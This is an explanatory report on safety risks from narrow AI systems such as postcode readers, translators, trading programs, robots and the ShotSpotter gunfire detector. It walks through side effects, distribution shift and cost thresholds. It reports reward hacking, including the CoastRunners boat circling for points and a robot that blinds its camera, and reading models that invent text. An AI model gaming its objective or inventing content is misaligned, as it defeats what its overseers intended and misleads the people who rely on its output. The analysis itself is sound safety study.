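# Near-term safety risks from narrow AI systems: handwriting recognition, translation, trading programs and robot controllers

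## What is a narrow AI system, and what counts as a safety risk from one?

A narrow AI system is trained or built to perform one task or a small set of related tasks. Examples include programs that turn scanned letters into typed text, translate product manuals, trade shares or control welding robots. Banks, archives and factories have relied on such systems for years. When a narrow system goes wrong, it can cause harm even if it can do nothing outside its task. For example, a patient may follow a mistranslated instruction, or a worker may lose a hand to a robot.

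Unlike a narrow system, a general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, including tasks once given to narrow systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, makes the same distinction and gives ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples of narrow tasks. *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, gives the example of a narrow model that spots faulty components on a production line. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently, and has no term for narrow models.

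"General-purpose" is a weaker description than "general AI", an older phrase for a machine that could do most of what people can do. *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015) used the older terms, describing the systems of its day as narrow and general AI as decades away. Much of the safety literature has since moved to general-purpose models, although narrow systems have remained in use. Bengio and colleagues limit their review to general-purpose models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) covers frontier models and the autonomous agents that developers build on them.

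### How developers make one

Suppose a postal service wants a machine to read the five handwritten digits of a postcode. Nobody can write rules for every way of drawing a 7, so the developers use machine learning, in which a program works out the pattern from examples. They collect tens of thousands of images of single digits, and people label each one with the correct digit to produce the training data.

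Next the developers choose an objective: the quantity that they train or program the system to make as large or as small as possible. For a digit reader it is usually an average penalty over the training images,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model, and $\theta$ the long list of adjustable numbers inside the model. The penalty $\ell$ grows as the model gives less probability to the correct digit. Training is a long run of small changes to $\theta$ that bring $L$ down. If the developers care about something that appears neither in $L$ nor in the data, training has no reason to produce it.

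In *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, Arnold and Toner (2021) describe the objective as a rule that captures what the system should do. Their sample rule for a program that finds photos of cats is to minimise the number of photos wrongly labelled "cat". A program that never labels anything "cat" satisfies that rule perfectly. The rule is only an illustration, but it shows how easily a sensible-sounding objective omits part of what the system should do.

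Then comes the test. The developers have kept back some of the labelled images, the test data, and the model has never trained on them. Say there are 10,000 of these and the model misreads 200. Its error rate is 2%, with a sampling uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points either way. That sounds good until one remembers that a postcode has five digits. If the mistakes fall independently, the chance of getting all five right is $0.98^5 \approx 0.90$, so about one envelope in ten carries a misread postcode. (The EU AI Act also names a separate set, validation data, with which developers tune the settings that training does not learn. Test data are for the independent check before the system goes on the market.)

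Like any result on held-out data, the 2% is also a reliable guide to performance in use only if the conditions of use resemble those of training. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) point out in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* that real settings often break this assumption. If the postal service collected its envelopes in one country and runs the machine in another, where people cross their sevens, the test has not measured the error rate the machine will have there.

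The last step is deployment, when the system is put into operational use. Tan and colleagues treat the learned model as one component of a larger software system, which may in turn control hardware such as a robot. In the postal example, the consequences of a misread digit also depend on the scanner, the sorting belt and the clerk who handles rejected envelopes.

### What goes in and what comes out

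A handwriting reader converts a picture of a page into typed text. The software commonly locates the lines of writing first, and a recognition model then converts each line into characters, as *Generalization of Text Line Segmentation for HTR in Historical Documents* (2026) describes. The purpose, according to *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026), is to read "with minimal human intervention", because archives hold far more pages than people could transcribe by hand.

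A translation system converts text from one language into another. Older neural systems learned from pairs of sentences, each an original with its human translation. The person who receives the translation often cannot read the original.

A trading program takes in market data, mainly the prices at which others are offering to buy and sell, and issues orders specifying what to trade, how much and at what price. Some programs have learned from past data when to trade, while others follow rules that a person wrote.

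A robot controller turns sensor readings, such as joint angles or camera images, into motor commands. A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer programmed. Developers train a learned controller on data or by trial and error. One recent type, the vision-language-action model, produces motor commands from camera images and an instruction in ordinary language.

Handwriting recognition and translation systems produce text, which usually causes harm only if a person or another system acts on it. Trading programs and robot controllers can act directly, often faster than a supervisor can respond.

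### General-purpose models in narrow jobs

A general-purpose model that a firm uses only to translate is narrow in use, though not in capability. This report covers such models because a wrong sentence in a contract does the same damage whichever kind of model wrote it. But the model still has its other capabilities. *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026) tested general-purpose models as document readers and had to give them the instruction "Extract the text from this image. Do not add any context." A purpose-built reader needs no such instruction because it can only transcribe. On a plain reading of the EU AI Act, a model likewise keeps its general-purpose status however a company markets it, while a product built on that model counts as a general-purpose *system* only if it can serve a variety of purposes.

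The same reasoning applies to robots. Bengio and colleagues list several robot models, including Gemini Robotics and OpenVLA, as general-purpose AI. A factory that uses one of them only to move boxes from a belt to a pallet has put it to narrow use.

By late 2026 this borderline case had become common in translation. On 12 December 2025 Google announced that it had moved Google Translate, for years the most familiar narrow translator, to its general-purpose Gemini models (Slator, *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*). Google describes text translation in Search and the Translate app as "built with Gemini". In February 2026 it announced further Gemini features that offer alternative phrasings and explain when to use them (Sheets, 2026).

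Translation researchers have also moved to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text. The 2024 report from WMT, a yearly machine translation (MT) contest, has the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet" (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For the 2026 contest, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, used LLMs to enter all 23 translation directions. Their system generates a pool of candidate translations for each passage, and language models then compare the candidates in pairs and vote for the best. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) states flatly that LLMs have surpassed the older neural translators, but it bases this claim on studies from 2023.

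Document reading is less settled. Boillet and colleagues write that specialised readers long dominated but that people increasingly use general-purpose models instead. In their test on 453 images in 29 languages, commercial general-purpose models gave the most consistent results. In the earlier comparisons they review, general-purpose models are competitive on modern English handwriting, but specialised systems still do better on German, multilingual and historical documents. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (2026) likewise found that several specialised readers were still competitive on particular measures, and that even the best model was far from exact transcription.

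*When Simpler Is Better* (2026) reports that a small handwriting recognition system trained on medieval manuscripts had a character error rate (roughly, the share of characters that a system gets wrong) of 14.6% on medieval Latin, much lower than that of models with more than three billion parameters. However, the system with the fewest character errors did not lead to the best translation of the text.

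A growing number of systems fall between narrow and general, because developers take a broadly trained model and train it further on one kind of material. *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) describes one such text reader, CHURRO. Its developers adapted a model that handles both images and text to 155 collections of historical documents, and got better accuracy than commercial alternatives at a fraction of the cost. CHURRO's purpose is narrow even though the model it came from is general, and purpose is the clearer basis for classifying a system.

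### Programs that never learned anything

Hand-written trading rules and fixed robot programs are clearly narrow, but it is doubtful that they are AI. The EU AI Act requires that an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate its output, and a robot that replays a stored sequence of positions infers very little. Bengio and colleagues define machine learning as learning from data without explicit programming, which excludes both. But their entry for narrow AI does not mention learning, and one of its examples is chess. Programs with hand-written evaluation rules played chess at a high level long before learned evaluation replaced them.

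Programs that follow written rules are included here because they show many of the same failures as learned programs in a simpler form. If a rule tells a program to sell whenever the price falls by 2%, an investigator can read the rule afterwards and see exactly why the program sold. With a learned program, the investigator has to interpret millions of numbers instead. Both kinds of program can be dangerous because they act quickly, are poorly suited to their surroundings or are not supervised attentively.

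Other lessons from fixed programs do not apply to systems that learn. A fixed program has no training data from which to pick up a false pattern, and an engineer can often correct it by changing a line of code. A robot accident from the 1980s is therefore good evidence about guards and fences, but poor evidence about neural networks. For each case, it helps to know whether the system learned its behaviour or followed written instructions.

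### Harm, accident and misuse

Harm here means death or injury, loss of money or property, or a wrongful decision about a person, such as a refused claim. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" overlaps with this one. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not clearly cover a trading firm losing its capital in an hour, unless lost money counts as harm to property.

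What counts as a safety risk also depends on whose harm is considered. Tan and colleagues note that older work on software risk looked mostly at threats to the organisation developing the software. In one scheme of twelve risks, only one, safety, covered effects on users, society or the environment, so harm to a bystander near a robot would hardly have been considered.

A hazard is an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. A robot arm that swings through a walkway is a hazard even when it hits nobody. Bengio and colleagues and the EU AI Act both define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Neither definition specifies how to combine them. Multiplying is common, and it makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €1 million equal to a certain loss of €1,000. A business with €100,000 in the bank would be unwise to treat the two alike, because losing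 €1 million could bankrupt it.

The severity of a risk depends heavily on what the system is used for. Tan and colleagues compare an image classifier that helps diagnose skin cancer with one that identifies Lego bricks, and an automated essay marker used for ungraded homework with the same marker used in a national examination. In each pair, the risks differ greatly even if the software makes the same mistakes.

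An accident is harm that neither the developer nor the user intended. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, as when a fraudster uses a translation program to write scam letters in a language he does not speak. Arnold and Toner draw the same distinction. Accidents are the main subject here, and they include more than malfunctions, because a system can also do unintended harm while working as designed.

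The EU AI Act uses the word "misuse" differently. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as any use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, whether or not it is malicious. If a nurse in a hurry gives a patient instructions through a translation app meant for tourists, that is probably misuse under the Act. If the patient then takes the wrong dose, that is an accident as the term is used here, because nobody meant any harm.

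Attacks by outsiders are hard to classify as either misuse or accidents. Arnold and Toner describe an experiment in which researchers made computer vision systems miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on them. Doing that on a public road would be misuse because the harm would be deliberate, although the car's maker and driver would both be innocent. Arnold and Toner discuss the stickers together with accidental failures on unfamiliar inputs. This grouping is reasonable because a system that a sticker can fool may also misread a sign under mud or snow.

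"Near-term" describes risks from systems that are in use now or could be within a few years without any further advance in what AI can do. In 2015 the word would have meant much the same as "narrow", but general-purpose models have since come into wide use and now pose near-term risks too. Near-term risks can also come from old systems. Arnold and Toner warned that the machine learning models of 2020 could still be running decades later, and pointed to the airlines, stock exchanges and federal agencies that still depended on COBOL, a programming language from 1960.

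## How can a system cause harm while doing only what it was built to do?

What a system "was built to do" can mean the purpose people had in mind, the objective the developers specified, or the behaviour that training produced. For the postcode reader described earlier, the purpose is to get letters to the right address, the objective is a low average penalty over a set of labelled images, and the behaviour is whatever the trained model does with the next envelope. These three often differ, though developers hope they will match.

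A system's objective differs from its intended purpose when the developers leave something out or measure the wrong thing. The system's behaviour can also differ from its objective, because training checks the behaviour against the objective only on the training data. Suppose a developer rewards a game-playing program for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. A program that has only learned to run right earns the same reward as one that has learned to look for coins. If the developer later moves the coin, the program that runs right will go straight past it.

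A system can cause harm even when its purpose, objective and behaviour all agree. A gunfire detector may detect gunfire, as its maker and buyer wanted, and still take police officers away from more urgent calls. Such harm can arise in at least five ways, and a single case may involve several.

### An objective that leaves something out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock over the vase if that saves it even a little time. The paper calls this a negative side effect.

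The designer could subtract points for a broken vase. But the room also has electrical sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything that a robot might damage. A more general repair is to penalise change itself:

$$R' = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, d(s_t, s_0)$$

Here $R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for moving the box, $d(s_t, s_0)$ measures how far the room's current state is from its starting state, and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference matters. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot with this objective would resist every change, including changes that people make. It might be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box, since going limp would drop it. The measure $d$ is also hard to define, because a spinning fan can count as either constant or constantly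 changing, depending on how the designer describes the room.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a review of recorded AI incidents, describes software that Starbucks used to allocate shifts by matching staff to predicted store traffic. Workers' schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. The software prioritized the chain's cost savings and did not account for workers' need for predictable hours and income. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship.

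Sometimes the objective does cover what the designers care about, but only through a proxy, a measurable stand-in that may not always match the real goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect progress in the race and used it as the reward.

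The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and knocked over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. For example, if a full race yielded 100 points and one turn of the lagoon yielded 9, twelve turns would yield 108 points, more than finishing the race.

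DeepMind (2020) explains the case as a fault in reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every position $s$ a value $\Phi(s)$ and pays the agent the difference for each move:

$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

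If a reward adds points for progress and subtracts them for moving back, an agent that circles back to its starting point gains nothing overall. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, however, the targets gave points again on every lap, so an agent could keep raising its score by going in circles.

The video game boat shows that a proxy can look reasonable to experienced developers until a system optimises it hard. The boat harmed nobody, and one agent cannot show how often commercial systems go wrong in this way. OpenAI itself writes that imperfect proxies often work well.

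### Inputs unlike the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to clean offices and is then used on a factory floor, where the same cleaning methods may be dangerous.

The postcode reader shows how quickly the damage can grow. It misread 2% of digits in its test, or about one postcode in ten. Suppose the postal service moves it to a country where four-fifths of sevens have a bar through the stem, and the reader gets half of those wrong. If one digit in ten is a 7, barred sevens make up 8% of all digits. The new error rate is

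$$0.08 \times 0.5 + 0.92 \times 0.02 \approx 0.058$$

and about one postcode in four now contains a mistake, again assuming that errors fall independently. The model itself has not changed at all.

A system's output may not reveal that anything is wrong. A digit recognizer with ten possible answers will classify a coffee stain as one of the ten digits unless its developers have given it a way to decline. Amodei and colleagues are particularly concerned about such silent errors. A mail-sorting machine that misreads addresses with high confidence may send letters to the wrong town for months, because the errors don't stop the machine and bring an engineer as a jam would.

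### Costs in the wrong proportion

An objective can include everything that matters and still give it the wrong weight. Consider a warehouse robot whose camera system estimates the probability $p$ that a person is in its path. A needless stop costs 1 unit, in lost time, and hitting a person costs 10,000. If the robot stops, its expected cost is $1 \times (1-p)$, because the stop is needless only when nobody is there. If it keeps going, the expected cost is $10{,}000 \times p$. Stopping is therefore the better choice whenever

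$$10{,}000\,p > 1 - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{1}{10{,}001}$$

or about 0.01%. The robot should stop even when it is 99.9% sure that the way is clear.

Suppose the engineers set the robot to stop only when $p$ is above 50%. This is the natural setting for getting as many correct answers as possible, because it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Consider 1,000 occasions on which $p$ is 1%. If that estimate is accurate, a person will be in the way on about ten of them, and the robot will drive on every time, for a total penalty of 100,000. Stopping on all 1,000 occasions would have given a penalty of 990. The robot has followed its specification exactly, and its camera system may be excellent.

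In general, the robot should stop when the probability of a collision exceeds $c_{\text{stop}} / (c_{\text{stop}} + c_{\text{hit}})$, where $c_{\text{stop}}$ is the penalty for a needless stop and $c_{\text{hit}}$ is the penalty for a collision. Someone has to choose these penalties, because no amount of training data will supply them. If the penalty for a collision is a million times the penalty for a needless stop, the threshold falls to about one in a million.

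The right threshold also works only if the system's estimates are accurate at very low probabilities. Suppose engineers collect 10,000 images that the system gave a 0.01% probability of containing a person, and find no people in any of them. They would get the same result about one time in twenty if the true rate were three times as high. An ordinary test set is far too small to check a threshold this low.

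### Speed, scale and tight coupling

Two booksellers let programs set their prices. One seller has a good reputation, so her program charges 30% more than her rival, while his program charges 1% less than she does. Each program is sensible by itself, but every round of updates multiplies the price by $1.3 \times 0.99 = 1.287$, so a €20 book costs about €3,100 after twenty rounds. The sellers have nearly three weeks to notice if the programs update once a day, but only twenty seconds if they update once a second.

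These programs are tightly coupled, meaning they are connected so directly that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Tight coupling is central to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, partly in response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are tightly coupled and have complex interactions. Such accidents are "normal" because the system's structure makes them possible, even if they are rare.

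*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which applies normal accident theory to AI, distinguishes normal accidents from component failures. When a component such as a pump fails, operators can identify it, but in a normal accident they cannot understand the events and interactions while the accident is happening. According to the paper, reorganising the system does not easily solve the problem, because decentralisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralisation reduces complexity but tightens the coupling.

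*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites Maas's 2018 argument that even narrow AI applications are prone to normal accidents, because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers have goals that compete with safety. The usual example from trading is the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

Scale adds to the danger even when systems are not coupled. When a program misapplies a rule, the error affects every client rather than only those of one caseworker. Hoffmann describes an Arkansas program that set the hours of home care for people with disabilities. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy and got the calculation wrong for more than 19% of beneficiaries. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

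### Integration harm: a gunfire detector in Chicago

Integration harm occurs when a system works as designed but is used in a setting it does not suit. Hoffmann uses the term for cases with no malfunction, misuse or attack. Examples include the Starbucks software and ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector that Chicago used until September 2024.

ShotSpotter uses microphones on buildings and street lights to detect gunfire. Machine learning software picks out possible gunshots and locates them, and a human reviewer then checks the recording. If the reviewer confirms a gunshot, the police send officers to search the spot. The system appeals to police forces because residents report only about 12% of gunfire, according to an estimate quoted in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024).

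Topper and Ferrazares studied what happened to everyone else who called the police. Chicago introduced the detector in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018, so they could compare how response times changed in districts that had just received it and in districts that had not. They used records of 911 calls from 2016 to 2022 and focused on Priority 1 calls, which involve an imminent threat of death, injury or major property damage.

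Once the system was running, it led to about 70 dispatches a day across the city, which took roughly 75 hours of officers' time. The number of gunfire reports needing a rapid response doubled. For Priority 1 calls, dispatchers took about a minute longer (23%) to find a free officer, and officers arrived about two minutes later (13%). The chance that a call ended in an arrest fell by 9%, a small absolute drop because only about 3% of calls had led to an arrest.

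The pattern of delays suggests that officers were too busy. Dispatch was delayed by 27% on days when a district had fewer officers than usual, and by 14% on better-staffed days. Each additional ShotSpotter dispatch in a district was associated with about six more seconds before an officer was free for a 911 call. The finding about arrival times is weaker than the one about dispatch times because officers failed to record their arrival in about 45% of cases, while dispatch times had no such gaps.

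Evidence that the detector worked as designed is limited. Topper and Ferrazares note that its maker claimed 97% accuracy but that nobody had tested this independently. Northeastern University's *ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime* provides some evidence that it did work, from research in Kansas City and Chicago. In both cities the system detected gunshots and brought officers to the scene sooner, but public safety did not improve.

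It is much less clear whether Chicago was worse off overall. According to the Star Tribune, the University of Chicago Crime Lab compared shootings on either side of the boundaries between districts with and without the detector. It found that the share of shooting victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower where ShotSpotter was live, against an overall rate of 17%. Alderman Bill Conway, quoted in FOX Chicago's *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, gives the Crime Lab's estimate as 85 lives saved a year. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in the number of gun victims, but the two results are compatible, because a detector could fail to prevent shootings and still get help to the wounded in time.

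Response times improved after the city switched the detector off. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Priority 1 responses became 2.36 minutes faster in areas that had lost the sensors and 1.10 minutes faster elsewhere. This fits the earlier finding, but the researchers did not conclude that the removal caused the improvement, according to CBS News' *Johnson administration tells Chicago City Council finding ShotSpotter replacement*. The delay also does not seem to be universal. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) describes a study that found no measurable effect on average response times in Detroit.

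If the effect depends on how many officers a city can spare, as the Chicago staffing figures suggest, the same detector could cause harm in one city but not in another. A laboratory test of its accuracy would not show this difference.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and its vocabulary

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, popularized much of the vocabulary for these failures. Public discussion of AI accidents at the time was mostly about superintelligent machines. The paper argued that people could discuss accidents more precisely by looking at existing machine learning systems.

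Amodei and colleagues sorted their five problems by where the design goes wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

- The objective may be wrong. This gives rise to *side effects*, such as the broken vase, and to *reward hacking*, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera.
- The objective may be right but too expensive to check often. The robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but it cannot ask the owner about every object. The paper's name for this is *scalable oversight*.
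- The objective may be right and the learning process may still cause harm. *Safe exploration* is about keeping a robot from trying a wet mop on an electrical socket to see what happens, and *distributional shift* is the problem of the barred sevens.

The paper acknowledges a sizeable earlier literature on exploration and distribution shift, and it treats the problems of wrong objectives as less studied.

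Several of the five problems appear in recent work on narrow tasks. *When Simpler Is Better*, the 2026 study of medieval Latin, found that character error was an imperfect proxy for a useful transcription, although no system had exploited the gap. Wu and colleagues' 2026 translation system uses language models to vote on candidate translations, which is a practical answer to the problem of scalable oversight because people could hardly judge every candidate. The voting also introduces a new proxy, because a translation can win the models' votes without being accurate.

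Distribution shift also remains a problem. In the comparisons that Boillet and colleagues reviewed in 2026, general-purpose models were competitive on modern English handwriting but not on historical documents, so accuracy on one kind of page is a poor guide to accuracy on another. Safe exploration is a narrower concern, which matters for robots that learn by trial and error around people or equipment but not for a document reader that finishes training before anyone uses it.

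The 2016 list does not cover integration harm. All five of its problems concern the objective or the learning process, and a better objective for ShotSpotter's software would not have put more officers on duty in Chicago. Hoffmann's review, nine years later, puts such cases in a separate category.

### Is this just bad engineering?

A sceptic could reply that engineers have always built things that met the specification but failed in use, and that the remedy is to write better specifications and test more carefully. Amodei and colleagues partly agree, writing that the issue "arises in almost any engineering discipline".

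The sceptic is right about some of the cases above. Anyone who wrote down the two costs would have seen that a 50% threshold was absurd. A competent review of the Arkansas program should have caught its treatment of diabetes. Before signing up a whole district, Chicago could have multiplied the expected number of alerts by the time each one takes. Perrow himself did not regard every disaster as a normal accident. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), he blamed the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on serious managerial failures, not on the technology. By his standard, most of these cases would also be failures of management.

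But the sceptic's remedy assumes that engineers can inspect what they have built. They can check a bridge against its drawings, but no equivalent document describes how a learned model will behave. They know the model's objective and its results on the inputs they tested, and the coin example shows that two quite different behaviours can produce identical results on those inputs. A specification also cannot name hazards that nobody has thought of, as the vase example shows. Good engineering still helps in both situations, but it has to include limits on what the system can do when it is wrong, because checking the model in advance will not be enough.

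A second weakness in the objection is that "better engineering" usually means a better component. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, criticises this habit in AI, arguing that many approaches confuse making a system safer with making it work better. It draws on systems safety, a discipline that attributes accidents to several contributing factors and looks for dangerous states of the whole system. In the case of ShotSpotter, for example, a more sensitive detector would pick up more gunfire, generate more dispatches and, with the same number of officers, leave 911 callers waiting longer.

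The objection is largely right that people could have prevented these harms, but it tends to look for the fault in the wrong place. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) holds the organisation responsible as well. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI system together must function as a "high-reliability organization", one that avoids catastrophic errors in dangerous work. Perrow was more pessimistic. He thought no amount of care could rule out accidents in a sufficiently complex and tightly coupled system. If he was right, the remaining option is to change the system's structure. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists several ways to do this, including keeping AI out of certain important functions and restricting its autonomy or the speed at which it interacts with other systems. For the two booksellers, it would be enough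 to require a person's approval before any price changed by more than 10% in a day.

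## What goes wrong when a machine reads handwriting?

The postcode reader in the earlier examples recognises one digit at a time, but most handwriting is not so neatly separated. A program that reads a letter or a prescription works in several stages and can go wrong at any of them.

### From a photograph to a line of text

The software first cleans the image, for example by straightening the page and sharpening the contrast, and then cuts it into lines. A mistake at this stage can remove text before recognition begins. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) tested a phone app that lists the medicines on a photographed prescription. At first the app recovered none of 45 handwritten entries. Many of the failures came from the cutting step, which drew upright boxes around the lines, so sloping handwriting came out as blank. With tilted boxes and a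 larger model, the app recovered 20 of the 45. One person wrote all the handwritten test sheets, so the results are weak evidence of how other prescription readers perform.

Next, a neural network scores the possible characters. Early systems needed the characters to be separated first, which *DRetHTR* (2026), a paper on a newer type of reader, describes as tedious. Later systems read the whole line in narrow slices. For each slice, the network gives a probability to every character and to a "blank", meaning that no new character starts there. A training method called connectionist temporal classification adds up the probabilities of all the slice-by-slice sequences that stand for the same text. For example, "7, 7, blank, 1" and "7, blank, 1, 1" both count towards "71".

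A decoder then picks the final text. In many systems it looks for the string $y$ with the highest value of

$$\log P_{\text{image}}(y \mid x) + \alpha \log P_{\text{language}}(y)$$

where the first term measures how well $y$ fits the image $x$, the second comes from a language model and measures how common $y$ is, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second.

Suppose the ink fits "tbe" with probability 0.6 and "the" with probability 0.3. The language model assigns "the" a far higher probability, so the decoder writes "the", which is almost certainly right. Now suppose a patient's surname is Marten. The ink fits "Marten" with probability 0.6 and "Martin" with probability 0.3, but the language model assigns "Martin" fifty times the probability of "Marten". With $\alpha = 1$, the decoder compares $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ with $0.3 \times 50 = 15$ and incorrectly writes "Martin".

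Many recent handwriting recognition systems have no separate language model whose influence can be reduced. *DRetHTR* describes two, TrOCR and DTrOCR, whose developers built the text-producing part from an existing language model. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, also have a preference for likely text built into the network.

A confidence score determines whether a person looks at the result. Jayaraman's app prompts the user for a new photograph if the score for the whole page is below 0.87. Such a score can hide a single doubtful digit. If 499 characters have a confidence of 0.99 and one digit has 0.5, the average is still 0.989. A strict threshold can also reduce how many medicines the app finds, and after the repairs this check had become the main limit.

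### Ten digits in a row

Spelling offers little help with numbers. If a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, both 4817 and 4877 are perfectly good numbers. Suppose a reader gets 99.5% of digits right and its errors are independent. The chance that it reads a ten-digit number correctly is

$$0.995^{10} \approx 0.951$$

so about 49,000 of a million forms will carry a wrong number.

A check digit catches most of these. In the scheme used for older ten-digit book numbers, the publisher chooses the last digit so that

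$$10d_1 + 9d_2 + 8d_3 + \dots + 2d_9 + d_{10}$$

is divisible by 11. (An X in the last place stands for ten.) For 0306406152 the sum is 132, or 12 × 11. If a reader takes the first 6 for an 8, the sum rises by 14 to 146, which 11 does not divide. The same happens with any single wrong digit, because a misreading changes the sum by a weight of at most 10 times a difference of at most 10, and 11 is prime.

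Of the 49,000 wrong numbers, about 47,800 contain exactly one wrong digit, and the scheme catches them all. Another 1,100 contain two or more, and roughly a tenth of those pass the check by chance. That leaves about 100 undetected errors in a million forms. In practice errors aren't independent, because untidy writing tends to spoil several digits on the same form. For the same accuracy per digit, fewer numbers are wrong in total, but a larger share of them have several wrong digits, which the check can miss.

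The scheme also doesn't show which digit is wrong, so somebody has to go back to the form. Doses, dates and sums of money have no check digit. But cheques give the amount in both words and figures, so software can compare its two readings.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

*Handwritten Text Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists character error rates for specialised line readers of 18.2% in 2009 and between 2.8% and 4.7% for several systems from 2021 to 2024. General-purpose models have since done better on some material. Generative History's *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* describes a late 2025 test on 50 English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 1.67% of characters wrong when every difference was counted, and 0.69% when punctuation, capitals and ambiguous or illegible text were excluded. According to the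 post, Transkribus, a well-known specialised system, has an error rate of about 8% on unfamiliar English documents and about 3% after users supply dozens of sample pages.

"Solves" is a strong word for a result on 50 documents in one language. Accuracy can also fall from one version to the next. Generative History later measured a higher strict error rate, 2.30%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available by then, so an archive that had tested it would have had to test again.

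Prescriptions are much harder. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent general-purpose models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian clinics. The models scored between 47% and 58% on the table of medicines, partly because a near miss there earned nothing. But they also got only 46% to 51% of the available credit on difficult entries that a human annotator could still read, even though near misses on those entries did earn credit.

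### Readers that correct the writer

The preference for likely text is clearest when the text is odd. Lee, Ak and colleagues (*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, 2026) altered about 5% of the characters on printed pages, keeping everything legible, and gave the pages to 15 systems. Traditional readers, which have essentially no language model, never changed a scrambled word back to the original. Most vision-language models did, for example by turning "prbolem" into "problem". Such reversals made up 59% of the errors that one of these models, olmOCR, made on scrambled words. Gemini 3 Flash made none, so vision-language models can avoid this error.

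Errors also spread to unaltered words. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 both got 0.35% of words wrong on clean pages. When some words on the page were scrambled, their error rates on the *other* words rose to 0.41% and 2.18%, respectively. A test on clean text would not have shown this difference. Lee and colleagues used printed text, and handwriting could make the problem worse because ambiguous letters can be read in more than one way.

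*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious changes in transcriptions of 175 pages, most of them typewritten, from the archives of Uruguay's dictatorship. Vision-language models had lower error rates overall than traditional readers, but some replaced people's names and countries with others, usually where the original was clearly legible, and added names to lists. Where nothing was readable, most invented plausible words, although they were instructed to mark such passages as illegible. Different models invented different words for the same patch, which suggests the words did not come from the image.

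Such changes barely raise an ordinary error rate. Replacing "Chile" with "China" alters two characters, or 0.1% of a 2,000-character page, but it could make the document useless to a historian tracing where a prisoner was taken.

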